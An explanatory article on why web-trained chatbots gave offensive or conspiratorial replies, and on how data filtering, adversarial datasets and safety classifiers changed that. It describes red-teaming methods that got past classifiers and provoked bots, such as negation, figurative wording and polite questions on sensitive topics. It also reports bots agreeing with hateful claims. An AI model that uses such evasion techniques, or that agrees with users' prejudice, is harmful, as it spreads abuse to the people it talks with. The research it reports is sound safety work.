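# Offensive and conspiratorial answers from chatbots trained on web text, and what data filtering and safer-dialogue datasets change

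## How a chatbot is made from web text, and what counts as a bad answer

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Nearly all current chatbots run on a language model, a statistical system trained on a very large body of text to learn which words tend to follow others. Much of that text comes from the open web, where people post insults, prejudice and conspiracy theories. Chatbots have repeated all of these in public. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay in March 2016 for using offensive language, and Meta's BlenderBot 3 drew complaints in 2022 for repeating conspiracy theories.

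Developers have tried to prevent offensive and conspiratorial answers at several stages. They can remove bad text before training (data filtering), collect conversations that teach safer replies (safer-dialogue datasets), train the model further after it has learned from web text, or check its replies before a user sees them. How much these methods help depends on how training uses text and on the kind of bad answer they are meant to prevent.

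### Learning to continue text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The quick brown fox", to take the example in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), it should put a high probability on "jumps". The training loss, which *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) sets out in its standard form, is

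loss = −Σ log p(next token | preceding text)

with the sum running over all the tokens of the text. A model that guesses blindly among 32,000 tokens pays 10.37 for each one. If it gives the right token a probability of one half it pays 0.69, and if it is certain and correct it pays nothing. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so as to bring the total down.

This formula doesn't account for whether the text is true or polite, so if the next word in a forum post was a slur, the slur is the correct prediction.

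Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, works out that a model flexible enough to fit anything would minimize its training loss by copying the frequencies of its corpus. The probability it gave a continuation would equal the number of times the context occurs with that continuation, divided by the number of times the context occurs. Real models only partly match these frequencies. Izzo compared the Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, against counts from their own training text. On 20% of the sampled contexts, the model's probabilities matched the corpus frequencies to within about half a percentage point. On the rest, the match ranged from good to none at all, though it generally improved with model size. To Izzo's surprise, the models matched the frequencies poorly on common contexts with a wide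 spread of continuations. A popular question with conflicting answers on the web is roughly that kind of context, so corpus frequencies show the direction in which pretraining pulls a model but are not a reliable forecast of its answers.

### From the web to an assistant

One of the main sources of text is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives billions of web pages. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes how developers clean its raw pages into usable corpora. One much-studied corpus is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, which *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced and *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) later examined. C4 starts from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Its filters drop fragments, placeholder text, pages that are probably not in English, and any page with a word from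 a list of obscenities. Of 1.4 trillion tokens of English text, the filters keep 156 billion, in 365 million documents.

Early chatbot builders took conversational text from Reddit. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020) contains 5.6 billion comments and 652 million submissions posted between June 2005 and April 2019, and the archive remained searchable until 2023. The first BlenderBot, described in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), was trained on 1.5 billion comments from Pushshift's archive to produce each comment from the thread before it. A model trained this way learns how people on Reddit answer one another, including how they quarrel, except for whatever the builders' filtering rules removed.

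At the end of pretraining the developer has a base model, which continues text and does nothing else. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add four more questions, since the web also contains lists of questions. Post-training is what turns it into an assistant. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published every stage of this path for one family of models, which makes it a convenient specimen. Pretraining took up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining, a shorter stage on more specialised text such as mathematics and code, took another 100 billion, and a stage on long documents took 50 or 100 billion depending on the model's size. Then came post-training in three steps:

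- fine-tuning on example conversations;
- preference training, on pairs of a better and a worse answer;
- reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a score for each answer adjusts the parameters.

For the larger model, producing the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. The two stages are not fully distinct, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instruction examples into midtraining, so the base model had already been trained on assistant-style text.

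Fine-tuning on conversations uses the same loss as pretraining, except that it is summed only over the assistant's tokens, and the user's words serve only as context. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) writes out this loss. The model is still learning to continue text, but it is now trained to predict only the assistant's replies in the developer's examples.

Retrieval adds input after training without changing the model. The system fetches web pages when it answers and places them in the text that the model continues. DeepMind's Sparrow, an early case that *Towards Explainable and Safe Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (2023) mentions, searched Google during conversations. The fetched pages can change an answer considerably. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) tested models with and without documents that supported a perspective the question asked for. On the simplest questions, GPT-5's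 faithfulness score rose from 33 to 68 with the documents, and its answers became less than half as long. But GPT-4.1's score for keeping to the requested perspective fell slightly, from 63.8 to 62.7. The experimenters used ideal documents matched to each question. A model that relies this heavily on good pages may well rely on bad ones too, and filtering the training corpus does not remove bad pages from what the system fetches.

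### Abuse, assent and promotion

People who complain about a chatbot's "toxic" answers often run together failures that have little in common except their source.

The most obvious kind of bad answer is abusive wording, such as slurs, insults and threats. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, call this the instigator effect and name it after Tay.

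A chatbot can also give a bad answer by politely agreeing with a user's false or prejudiced claim. Dinan and colleagues give the example of "I agree with you!", an otherwise harmless reply that becomes harmful after a hateful statement. They call this the yea-sayer effect, after ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that repeated users' phrases back to them. The same pattern appears in web text. *Just Say No* (2021) examined Reddit threads and found that 42% of human responses agreed with toxic comments, while only 13% agreed with safe ones. DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations, was also about twice as likely to agree when the comment was offensive. Dinan and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment in which Cercas Curry and Rieser trained a model on data they had filtered semi-automatically. The model produced less offensive output but still responded inappropriately to users' abuse. This is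 some evidence, from one simple early model, that a chatbot can become less abusive without becoming less likely to agree with harmful claims.

Active promotion of a conspiracy theory is another kind of failure, in which the chatbot itself puts the theory forward or argues for it, and can do so in the tone of an encyclopaedia. Recognising this failure requires a definition of a conspiracy theory, and scholars do not agree on one. Nefes, Martínez Escobar and González-Albo (2026) compared 107 academic definitions in *How conspiracy theories are defined*. Most share a core of intention (84% of definitions), a coalition of actors (75%) and secrecy (72%). Only 36% include malevolence, and about nine in ten contain no judgement of the quality of the reasoning.

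Such neutral definitions include even accepted accounts of real plots. *Conspiracy Theories* points out that the accepted account of the Gunpowder Plot of 1605, in which Guy Fawkes and others planned to blow up the English Parliament, counts as a conspiracy theory under them. *Some problems with particularism* objects that this is not even approximately how people use the term, and gives the official explanation of the September 11 attacks as another example. The psychologists Douglas and Sutton offer a definition closer to ordinary usage, which *Latent Profile Analysis of Generic Conspiracy Beliefs* quotes. They define a conspiracy theory as a belief that two or more actors have worked together in secret towards some end, and that the plot matters to the public but is not publicly known. Such beliefs oppose the publicly accepted account, and as a group they are more likely to be false than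 other beliefs, though any single one may be true.

The narrower sense of "conspiracy theory" is the useful one for judging a chatbot. In this sense, a conspiracy theory explains events as a group's secret plot, despite a well-supported public account to the contrary. A chatbot gives a bad answer when it presents such a theory as true. Explaining what believers in a faked moon landing claim, and why they are wrong, is not a bad answer, even though it uses much of the same vocabulary as a believer would.

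### How a toxicity classifier scores text

For years, filters and safety tests usually relied on a toxicity classifier to find bad text among billions of documents. Human raters label some comments, and a model trained to predict those labels then scores new text from 0 to 1. The best-known example is Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make people leave the conversation, a definition that doesn't depend on whether the comment is true.

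The user of the classifier picks a threshold, often 0.5 or 0.7, and treats every text that scores at or above it as toxic. Citing Jigsaw's own documentation, *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw normalised the scores on an artificial set of half toxic and half harmless comments, so that a score corresponds neither to agreement among readers nor to how common toxicity is. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) instead takes a score of 0.7 to mean that seven readers in ten would find the comment toxic. The first reading is better supported, and it makes the score more a way of ranking texts than a measurement of harm.

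Hartmann and colleagues list other weaknesses of Perspective. It scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so a long web page submitted whole would have been scored only on its opening lines. Jigsaw retrained the model without notice, and when other researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Perspective also misses implicit hate, which *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) describes as coded language, subtle dehumanisation and stereotyping. Online communities develop this kind of speech to get past moderators. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will end on December 31, 2026. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so uses the same notion of toxicity.

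Perspective did not consider the conversation around a comment, and *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) gave the open classifiers it compares each comment's text without the comment it replied to. A classifier used this way gives "I agree with you!" the same score whatever the other person has just said.

A few measures describe how well a classifier detects toxic text. Recall is the share of toxic texts that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 1 only when both are 1, and it approaches 0 if either does.

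When toxic text is rare, even a small false-positive rate can mean that many of the flagged posts are harmless. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that, in one sample of posts from general AI communities, the detector flagged 3.1% as toxic, while human labellers marked 1.8%. In the best case, where the detector caught every toxic post, its false-positive rate would be only 1.3%, but 42% of the flagged posts would be harmless and F1 would be 0.73. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also produces more false alarms. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), which applied Perspective to Hindi posts, used a threshold of 0.2 because 0.1 caught more toxic speech but gave a lower F1. Some failures are also harder to detect automatically than others. The classifiers in *Just Say No* reached an F1 of 0.71 for offensive language but averaged 0.53 across the categories of stance, meaning whether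 a reply agrees with the comment before it.

### What removing text does to an average and to a single conversation

The numbers in this example are invented. A question appears 1,000 times in a corpus. It appears 900 times in ordinary contexts, where 2% of the replies are conspiratorial, and 100 times in a conspiratorial forum, where 60% are. A developer then removes 90 of the 100 forum contexts, along with their replies, regardless of what the replies say.

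| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contexts (conspiratorial replies) | 900 (18) | 900 (18) |
| Forum contexts (conspiratorial replies) | 100 (60) | 10 (6) |
| Conspiratorial share overall | 7.8% | 2.6% |
| Conspiratorial share after a forum-like opening | 60% | 60% |

An ideal predictor of the kind Izzo describes reproduces the last two rows. When a tester asks it the question in a representative mix of contexts, conspiratorial answers fall by two thirds. But a user who opens in the style of the forum sees no change, because six replies out of ten is the same proportion as sixty out of a hundred. Pretraining favours this sensitivity to context. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) observes that a model can exploit any hint in the prompt that makes the next token less uncertain, and a forum's style is a strong hint.

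The result assumes that ten remaining examples are enough to learn from. A real model may need more, in which case filtering would also make the conspiratorial answer less likely after a forum-like opening. Alternatively, the model may learn the forum's habits from its threads on other questions and need fewer than ten. Only experiments can settle which happens.

The result also depends on what the filter removes. If the developer had removed 90% of the forum's conspiratorial replies and kept all the sensible ones, six of the remaining 46 replies would be conspiratorial, and the rate after a forum-like opening would drop from 60% to 13%. But that requires a filter that can recognise polite conspiratorial replies, and a classifier trained to detect rudeness is poorly suited to this.

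## Why early web-trained bots gave offensive replies, 2016 to 2020

Histories of offensive chatbots usually start with Tay, which was unusual because it kept learning from its users after its release. Most later bots gave offensive replies even though they had stopped learning before release.

### Tay

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing unit released the chatbot Tay on March 23, 2016, according to Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Tay wrote on Twitter in the style of a 19-year-old woman and used other people's replies to refine its model of conversation, according to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*. Its website advertised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Motherboard reported that in less than 24 hours Tay was posting racist messages, praising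 Hitler and denying the Holocaust. Microsoft took it offline.

Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised that Friday for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". He wrote that they did not reflect how Microsoft had designed Tay, and that the company would bring it back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. He also pointed to XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, which had never faced this kind of abuse. Microsoft's account attributed the failure mainly to Tay's audience. This explanation is incomplete, because Microsoft had also decided to let that audience supply training material.

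When a bot keeps learning from users after release, a small hostile group can change its answers for everyone. But the operator can trace bad replies to the users who taught them. *A Safe Collaborative Chatbot for Smart Home Assistants* describes a trial of Safebot, which learned replies from its users. After other users repeatedly flagged replies that two people had taught, everything those two had contributed was removed from the main dataset.

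Users cannot retrain a bot that learned from a fixed corpus. A user's insult becomes part of the text the model is continuing, so it can affect later replies in that conversation but not in anyone else's. The abuse in the bot's training text comes from millions of pages written by people who did not know a chatbot would be trained on them, so removing a few people's writing would not remove it.

### Toxic text from harmless prompts

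Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, measured how often models of this fixed kind write toxic text. They tested five set-ups, all of them base models:

- GPT-1, which learned from books;
- GPT-2, which learned from 40 GB of web pages that Reddit users had linked to;
- GPT-3, a far larger model with 175 billion parameters, which learned from web pages, books and Wikipedia;
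- CTRL, whose training texts each began with a label for their source, run here with its label for web text;
- CTRL-Wiki, the same model run with its label for Wikipedia.

The prompts came from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training corpus. The researchers split it into sentences and scored each one for toxicity with Perspective. Because toxic sentences are rare, the researchers drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the 0-to-1 scale. They then cut each sentence in half and scored the first half, about 12 tokens long, on its own. This gave 21,744 toxic prompts, with scores of 0.5 or more, and 77,272 non-toxic ones.

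Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, which Perspective also scored. The researchers judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 texts themselves. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the web documents but only 80% of the GPT-2 texts, so the scores are somewhat less trustworthy for the models' output than for human writing.

In some of the tests, the model received no prompt, only the marker that opens a text. The researchers collected 10,000 of these outputs from each of five set-ups. In a batch of 100, the most toxic output could be expected to score above 0.5 for toxicity in all five set-ups. In a batch of 1,000, it could be expected to score above 0.9 in most of them. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic output in 33% of batches of 25.

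Prompts made this more likely. The table gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic.

| Model | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL | 50% | 85% |
| CTRL-Wiki | 44% | 82% |

GPT-3 did no better than GPT-2 despite being larger. Gehman and colleagues suggest that the two models gave similar results without prompts because OpenAI had designed GPT-3's training data to resemble GPT-2's.

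The figures for harmless prompts sound worse than they are because a model gets 25 chances to fail on each prompt. If every harmless prompt were equally risky, GPT-2 would reach 48% by writing a toxic continuation 2.6% of the time. The same calculation gives 8.1% for toxic prompts. Prompts differ in risk, so the true averages are higher, but how much higher cannot be calculated from the published figures.

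The harmless prompts are also atypical. By design, half of the sentences scored as toxic, but only about 22,000 of the first halves did, so more than a third of the harmless prompts came from sentences that were toxic as a whole. Among the prompts on which every model produced highly toxic text, the innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or to stop partway through a phrase such as "full of", which is easily completed with an obscenity. The experiment shows that a base model can produce toxic text without provocation, but it gives a poor estimate of how often a polite user would have seen this happen.

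### What GPT-2 had read

Gehman and colleagues then searched the training text for the source of the behaviour. About 2.1% of the documents in OpenWebText scored as toxic. The share was 4.3% in the corpus OpenAI used to train GPT-2, although OpenAI had used a blocklist of offensive subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) and "bad" words. The two corpora cover different periods, so comparing them isn't a clean test of the blocklist.

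OpenAI had not published the URLs of the pages in its corpus, so the researchers searched for near-duplicates in OpenWebText, where they could look up each document's source. They found at least 2.3 million documents that appear in both corpora. At least 272,000 of these, or 12% of those with a reliability rating, came from news sites of low or mixed reliability. Across OpenWebText, less reliable sites also tended to have a larger share of toxic documents, though the correlation was moderate (a rank correlation of −0.35).

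At least 212,000 documents in OpenWebText came from links shared on subreddits that Reddit has banned or quarantined (restricted access to). At least 63,000 of these documents are also in GPT-2's corpus. GPT-2 learned from at least 40,000 pages shared on The_Donald, a quarantined subreddit, and from 4,000 shared on WhiteRights, a banned one. These counts need some caution because the corpus contains the linked pages but not the forum discussions of them, and a link on a hostile forum may well lead to an ordinary news report.

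The news figures matter more than the toxicity scores for conspiracy theories. A toxic share of 4.3% would mean about 99,000 toxic documents among the 2.3 million shared ones. Even if all of them came from unreliable news sites, a filter that removed them would leave more than 170,000 documents from unreliable sites.

### Agreement with offensive comments

Gehman and colleagues' experiments could not detect a bot that politely agrees with a bigot. *Just Say No* looked for such agreement, and also found that Reddit users agree more readily with offensive comments than with safe ones.

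The researchers collected 2,000 Reddit threads from May to October 2019, half from Reddit at large and half from subreddits with a reputation for offensive content. In half of each group, a classifier had flagged the last comment as offensive. The researchers had GPT-3 and DialoGPT, a dialogue model trained on Reddit, each add a reply to every thread. GPT-3's prompt introduced the text as a conversation between people on Reddit, so its task was to write like a Reddit user.

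Five crowd workers then labelled every comment for offensiveness and for its stance towards the comments before it. A comment was labelled "offensive" or "agrees" if at least two of the five chose that label. The workers often disagreed, scoring 0.42 for offensiveness and only 0.22 for stance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The combined labels closely matched those of a careful in-house annotator, but that check covered just 40 threads.

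GPT-3 produced 389 offensive replies out of 2,000, and DialoGPT produced 179. Both models' replies agreed more often with offensive comments than with safe ones. DialoGPT's developers had removed training threads that contained offensive phrases, which apparently removed much of the swearing from its replies but left a good deal of the contempt. Only 3% of its offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 40% of GPT-3's and 66% of those by Reddit users.

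People agree more with offensive comments than with safe ones. *Just Say No* proposes that this happens because readers who dislike an offensive comment mostly don't answer it, so those who do answer are disproportionately sympathetic. An automatic count over 5 million threads found the same difference throughout six months, with agreement three times as common after offensive comments. If the proposed explanation is right, a model trained on these threads learns a distorted picture of human opinion, because readers who don't reply leave no text for it to learn from.

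A further test used 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment. Human annotators marked 26% of DialoGPT's replies as offensive and 21% as agreeing with the comment. Facebook had fine-tuned BlenderBot on polite conversations, and only 14% of its replies were offensive, but 26% agreed, often with openings like "I know right?". BlenderBot's replies also made sense far more often (91% against 65%), which may partly explain why it agreed more, since incoherent replies rarely express agreement.

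Fine-tuning DialoGPT gives the clearest evidence that politeness and agreement are separate. Training it on inoffensive replies cut the share of replies that classifiers labeled offensive from 30% to 16%, but raised the share labeled as agreeing from 14% to 18%. Training it on replies that were both inoffensive and neutral in stance lowered the original shares to 18% offensive and 9% agreeing. The classifiers made many mistakes, and human annotators found smaller improvements from the neutral training, with 18% of replies offensive and 17% agreeing.

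### Four mechanisms behind an offensive reply

When someone tells a web-trained bot that everyone from a certain country is a thief, at least four mechanisms can make the reply offensive.

By default, a language model reproduces patterns that were frequent in its training text. GPT-2 shows this most simply because it produced toxic text without a prompt, so no user could have provoked it. At least one output was toxic in 33% of batches of 25, which corresponds to about 1.6% of single outputs. That is the same order of magnitude as the 4.3% of documents in its training corpus that were toxic, but the comparison is rough because one figure counts outputs and the other counts documents. CTRL is better evidence because giving the same model the Wikipedia label made its unprompted text noticeably less toxic. A model can also give a false answer in civil language when a popular error is the most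 likely continuation.

The user's message then changes which of those patterns are likely. On the web, hostile text tends to be followed by more hostile text, so a model that predicts well will match the tone of its prompt. This is why toxic prompts raised every rate in the table. *GLaM* (2021) ran a similar test on a later base model and also found that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompts.

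CTRL matched the tone of its prompts so strongly that a dozen words were apparently enough to override its Wikipedia label, which indicated the kind of text to produce. Given harmless prompts, it produced toxic text 44% of the time with the Wikipedia label (CTRL-Wiki) and 50% of the time with the web label. Gehman and colleagues call the CTRL-Wiki result surprising for a model trained "on just Wikipedia", but their appendix describes CTRL as a single model also trained on web text.

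More narrowly, language models tend to copy words from the text they are continuing, including swearwords and the names of groups. In the experiments of Gehman and colleagues, GPT-2 was more likely to use profanity when the prompt contained some, with a correlation of 0.17. It was also more likely to mention a group that the prompt had mentioned, with a larger correlation for "woman", "gay" and "black" (0.13) than for "man", "straight" and "white" (0.08). These correlations are weak. The largest accounts for about 3% of the variation, and part of that may come from the model matching the prompt's tone rather than copying its words.

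Last, the bot's reply can agree or disagree with the user's claim, and training on the Reddit threads makes agreement more likely. The bot in the example could answer "I know, right?", which contains no hostile words, so a list of banned words would not block it.

The experiments do not measure how much each mechanism contributes to a given reply, but they show that removing any one factor does not eliminate offensive output. GPT-2 produced it with no prompt, and so without a hostile user, and DialoGPT produced it even after most of the profanity was filtered from its training data.

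### How people talk to bots

Three of these mechanisms depend on what the user writes, so a bot's failure rate depends heavily on its users, and people tend to be coarse with public chatbots. In 2015 Hill and colleagues found almost 30 times as much profanity in conversations with Cleverbot, a popular web chatbot, as in online conversations between people. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, a review, similarly describes conversations with chatbots as having more and shorter messages and more swearing. Some of this swearing may have been friendly rather than abusive.

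De Angeli and Carpenter found that 10% of users' words in the logs of Jabberwacky, an entertainment chatbot, related to insults or offensive language, according to *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis* (2023). Across such studies, abuse made up from 10% to over 40% of people's comments to artificial agents, according to *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (Strait et al., 2018).

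*ConvAbuse* (2021) collected 20,710 ratings of 6,837 examples from conversations with three systems. Of these examples, 27% were labelled abusive by at least one annotator, which is a generous criterion, and 20% of the individual ratings marked abuse. Alana v2, which had a female name and voice, received the most abuse and significantly more sexual harassment than the other two.

These numbers vary widely because the systems and the definitions differ. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* questions whether such behaviour towards AI assistants is widespread and whether it carries over to people. But even the lowest figure means that a public bot will receive many hostile messages.

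Bad bots may also provoke some of the abuse they receive. *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis* starts from the premise that people swear at a machine when it behaves oddly without explaining why, rather than whenever something goes wrong. The crowd workers in *Just Say No* found about a quarter of DialoGPT's replies implausible, so its users would often have had reason to swear, and the swearing would have become the context for the next reply.

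Annotators marked 9% of DialoGPT's replies as offensive in the mixed sample of threads, and 26% when the last comment was offensive. The comparison is rough because different people applied different rules in the two cases. Still, a developer who tested such a bot only on pleasant conversation would have badly underestimated how often the public would see offensive replies.

These failure rates all come from older kinds of model. GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3, CTRL and GLaM were base models, DialoGPT had learned to imitate Reddit threads, and BlenderBot had only a small amount of further training on polite conversation. None had gone through the post-training that produces a current assistant, so their failure rates don't describe one.

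Bots in companion apps, where people chat with an artificial friend or partner, still go along with hostile users as the early web-trained bots did. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) used OpenAI's moderation tool to identify harmful exchanges in such conversations, and found that users overwhelmingly started them. The bots went along with about 60–70% of the sexual and violent messages and about 45% of the harassment, and rarely refused or deflected. Companion bots are designed to be agreeable, and some of their users presumably wanted these replies, so the result does not carry over to general assistants.

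## The first safer-dialogue datasets, 2019 to 2022

If people who dislike hostile comments mostly stay silent, as *Just Say No* proposes, web text contains few good replies to abuse. From 2019, researchers paid crowd workers to write the missing examples. Facebook AI Research, the group behind BlenderBot, did much of this work, starting with an attempt to build a classifier that people could not easily fool.

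### Build it, break it, fix it

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) adapted a strategy for writing secure software in which some people build a program and others try to break it. They began with a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. It reached an F1 of 0.83 for offensive messages on comments of the same kind.

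Crowd workers then tried to write messages that the classifier passed as safe but that they themselves thought were not "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". A worker could earn up to five points in a session, with two tries at each point. After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on them and had workers try to fool the new version. They did this three times.

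The average score fell from 4.56 points against the original classifier to 2.56 and then 1.6. Between 1% and 3% of the messages written to beat a classifier contained a word from a list of obscenities, compared with 18% of messages from other workers who were simply asked to write something offensive. The workers trying to beat a classifier relied more on negation, on figurative language ("snakes hiding in the grass") and on facts that a reader has to know already, such as that many cultures find eating cats offensive.

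On a test set of adversarial messages, a classifier trained on the ordinary offensive messages reached an F1 of only 0.42. Training on the adversarial ones raised this to 0.68, but the classifier also flagged more harmless comments as offensive. On the Wikipedia comments, its recall rose from 0.82 to 0.86, while its precision dropped from 0.85 to 0.71.

In the last round, workers saw part of a friendly conversation and had to continue it offensively. Their average score went back up to 2.89, because they could now insult someone using what that person had said. One worker replied "reading the menu doesnt count" to a person who liked reading more than cooking. After retraining, the best classifier reached an F1 of 0.66 with the earlier conversation included and 0.59 with only the last message.

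### Provoking a bot

People wrote every message in those rounds, and a bot may be offensive in ways those messages didn't show. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) therefore had crowd workers try to provoke chatbots into offensive replies. Meta later used the resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), for BlenderBot 3.

Workers in the earlier project tried to write offensive messages that a classifier would miss, whereas workers for BAD tried to get a bot to write something offensive and could stay polite themselves. Each conversation ran for 14 turns. After every bot reply, the worker estimated how much of the population would consider it unsafe, from nearly nobody to more than half, and other workers later checked the labels.

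The dataset has 5,784 dialogues with 78,874 utterances. About 40% of the utterances are offensive, and bots produced a third of those. The bots replied offensively to about one in three offensive messages and to 12.9% of inoffensive ones. Many workers began by swearing at the bot. When the researchers advised them to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead, the workers wrote fewer offensive messages and the bots wrote more. Workers got better at eliciting offensive replies with practice. They also succeeded more often late in a conversation, perhaps because they had found that bot's weak spots.

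### Bots with no protection

Xu and colleagues first tested several existing models. They generated replies to 2,000 Reddit threads and scored the replies with a word list and with a classifier from the 2019 project. They also generated replies to 180 conversations from BAD and had three people judge whether each reply was acceptable. The Reddit-trained model in the table is BlenderBot before its fine-tuning on polite conversations.

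| Who replied | Flagged by classifier (Reddit threads) | Contained a listed word (Reddit threads) | Acceptable (provoked conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit users | 16.5% | 8.8% | – |
| Reddit-trained model | 19.3% | 4.9% | 57.2% |
| BlenderBot | 10.0% | 1.7% | 55.0% |
| DialoGPT | 21.4% | 0.1% | 52.8% |
| GPT-2 | 8.0% | 5.7% | 59.4% |

Fine-tuning on cleaner dialogue roughly halved the flagged replies on Reddit threads. The improvement evidently didn't carry over to conversations where someone tried to provoke the model, since the gap there between 57.2% and 55.0% was only four replies out of 180.

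DialoGPT almost never used a listed word, yet the classifier flagged its replies more often than those of Reddit users. As in *Just Say No*, filtering the training data, which also removed whole subreddits, seems to have changed the model's vocabulary more than the content of its replies.

Blocking listed words during generation had a similarly small effect. The share of BlenderBot's replies that were flagged fell from 10.0% to 9.1% with one word list and to 7.9% with another. The model still produced the same replies in different words.

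### A classifier in front of the bot

The most effective remedy in the *Recipes* experiments was a two-stage model. A classifier checks both the user's message and the bot's draft reply. If it flags either, the system replaces the draft with a non-sequitur that asks whether the user wants to talk about something else and suggests one of 1,087 harmless topics. When a user said he went to the park to steal things, BlenderBot on its own answered that this sounded like a lot of fun, while the version with the classifier suggested talking about Cheetos.

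How well this works depends on the classifier:

| BlenderBot with | Acceptable (provoked conversations) | Non-sequiturs (ordinary chat) |
|---|---|---|
| no classifier | 55.0% | – |
| the 2019 classifier | 78.2% | 4.9% |
| a newer classifier, same training sets | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| a classifier also trained on BAD | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| the BAD classifier and a topic classifier | 96.6% | 4.8% |

The newer classifier probably did better than the 2019 one because the researchers had pretrained it on Reddit conversations. The topic classifier in the last row detects politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships, whatever the tone. With that classifier alone, the bot changed the subject in 8% of ordinary replies, and people preferred the unprotected BlenderBot for a long conversation by 63% to 37%. They showed no significant preference between the unprotected bot and one with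 the BAD classifier alone.

These results are a large improvement, but 94.4% probably overstates how well the system would have done against determined users, because its classifier was trained on conversations from the same collection as the test. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.81 on BAD's test utterances, compared with about 0.61 for classifiers not trained on BAD, but it did no better than the others on older test sets.

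The choice of test conversations also favoured the new classifier. Workers had held them with six bots, two of which ran behind one of the earlier classifiers. Workers talking to those two bots could look for gaps in the earlier classifiers, but nobody had yet tried this with the new one. In the 2019 project, workers still scored 1.6 points out of five against a classifier that the researchers had already retrained twice, so a new round of attacks would very likely have lowered the 94.4%.

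BAD's labels are uncertain. On the agreement scale used in *Just Say No*, where 1 is perfect, the workers who checked BAD scored 0.53 on whether an utterance was offensive and 0.41 on the kind of offence. The labels therefore depend on how the researchers combined the votes. In the conference version of *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), a bot's reply counted as unsafe if at least half of its raters marked it unsafe. It also counted if the worker who had provoked it thought that half the population would object, even if every other rater disagreed. All the raters were English speakers in the United States, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that majority labels can miss what offends a minority.

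The researchers' own examples of failure include replies with no offensive words. When asked whether it had a least favourite country, the bot with the BAD classifier said it lived in the U.S. and hated it there. When asked whether it would kill someone if nobody could see, it called this a tough question and said it didn't know if it could, a reply that is alarming only because of the question. Even the best system failed on 3.4% of the provoked conversations, and the researchers leave open whether that is good enough for release.

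### Baking the change of subject into the model

A two-stage model needs computing power for both the chatbot and the classifier, and anyone who downloads an openly released chatbot can leave out the classifier. Xu and colleagues therefore tried to train the same behaviour into the chatbot itself, an approach they called "baked-in" safety.

The researchers ran a classifier over the training conversations. Wherever it flagged the last message or the reply, they replaced the reply with a non-sequitur, then trained the model as usual. Ordinary filtering would have deleted these examples, but they argued that a model that has never seen abuse doesn't know how to respond to it and, since their models often copied the user's words, might repeat the abuse.

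One version learned this way from the start of pretraining. On Reddit threads, the classifier flagged only 0.1% of its replies, but 97.2% of the replies changed the subject. Only about 30% of the Reddit training examples contained anything that a classifier flagged, so most of these changes of subject were probably unnecessary.

The same model changed the subject in 0.4% of its replies to friendly conversations between crowd workers, and never did so when people chatted with it normally. When people tried to provoke it, 68.3% of its replies were acceptable. A plausible explanation is that it had learned to change the subject when messages were written in the style of Reddit. Politely worded provocations look more like friendly chat, so it answered many of them as ordinary conversation.

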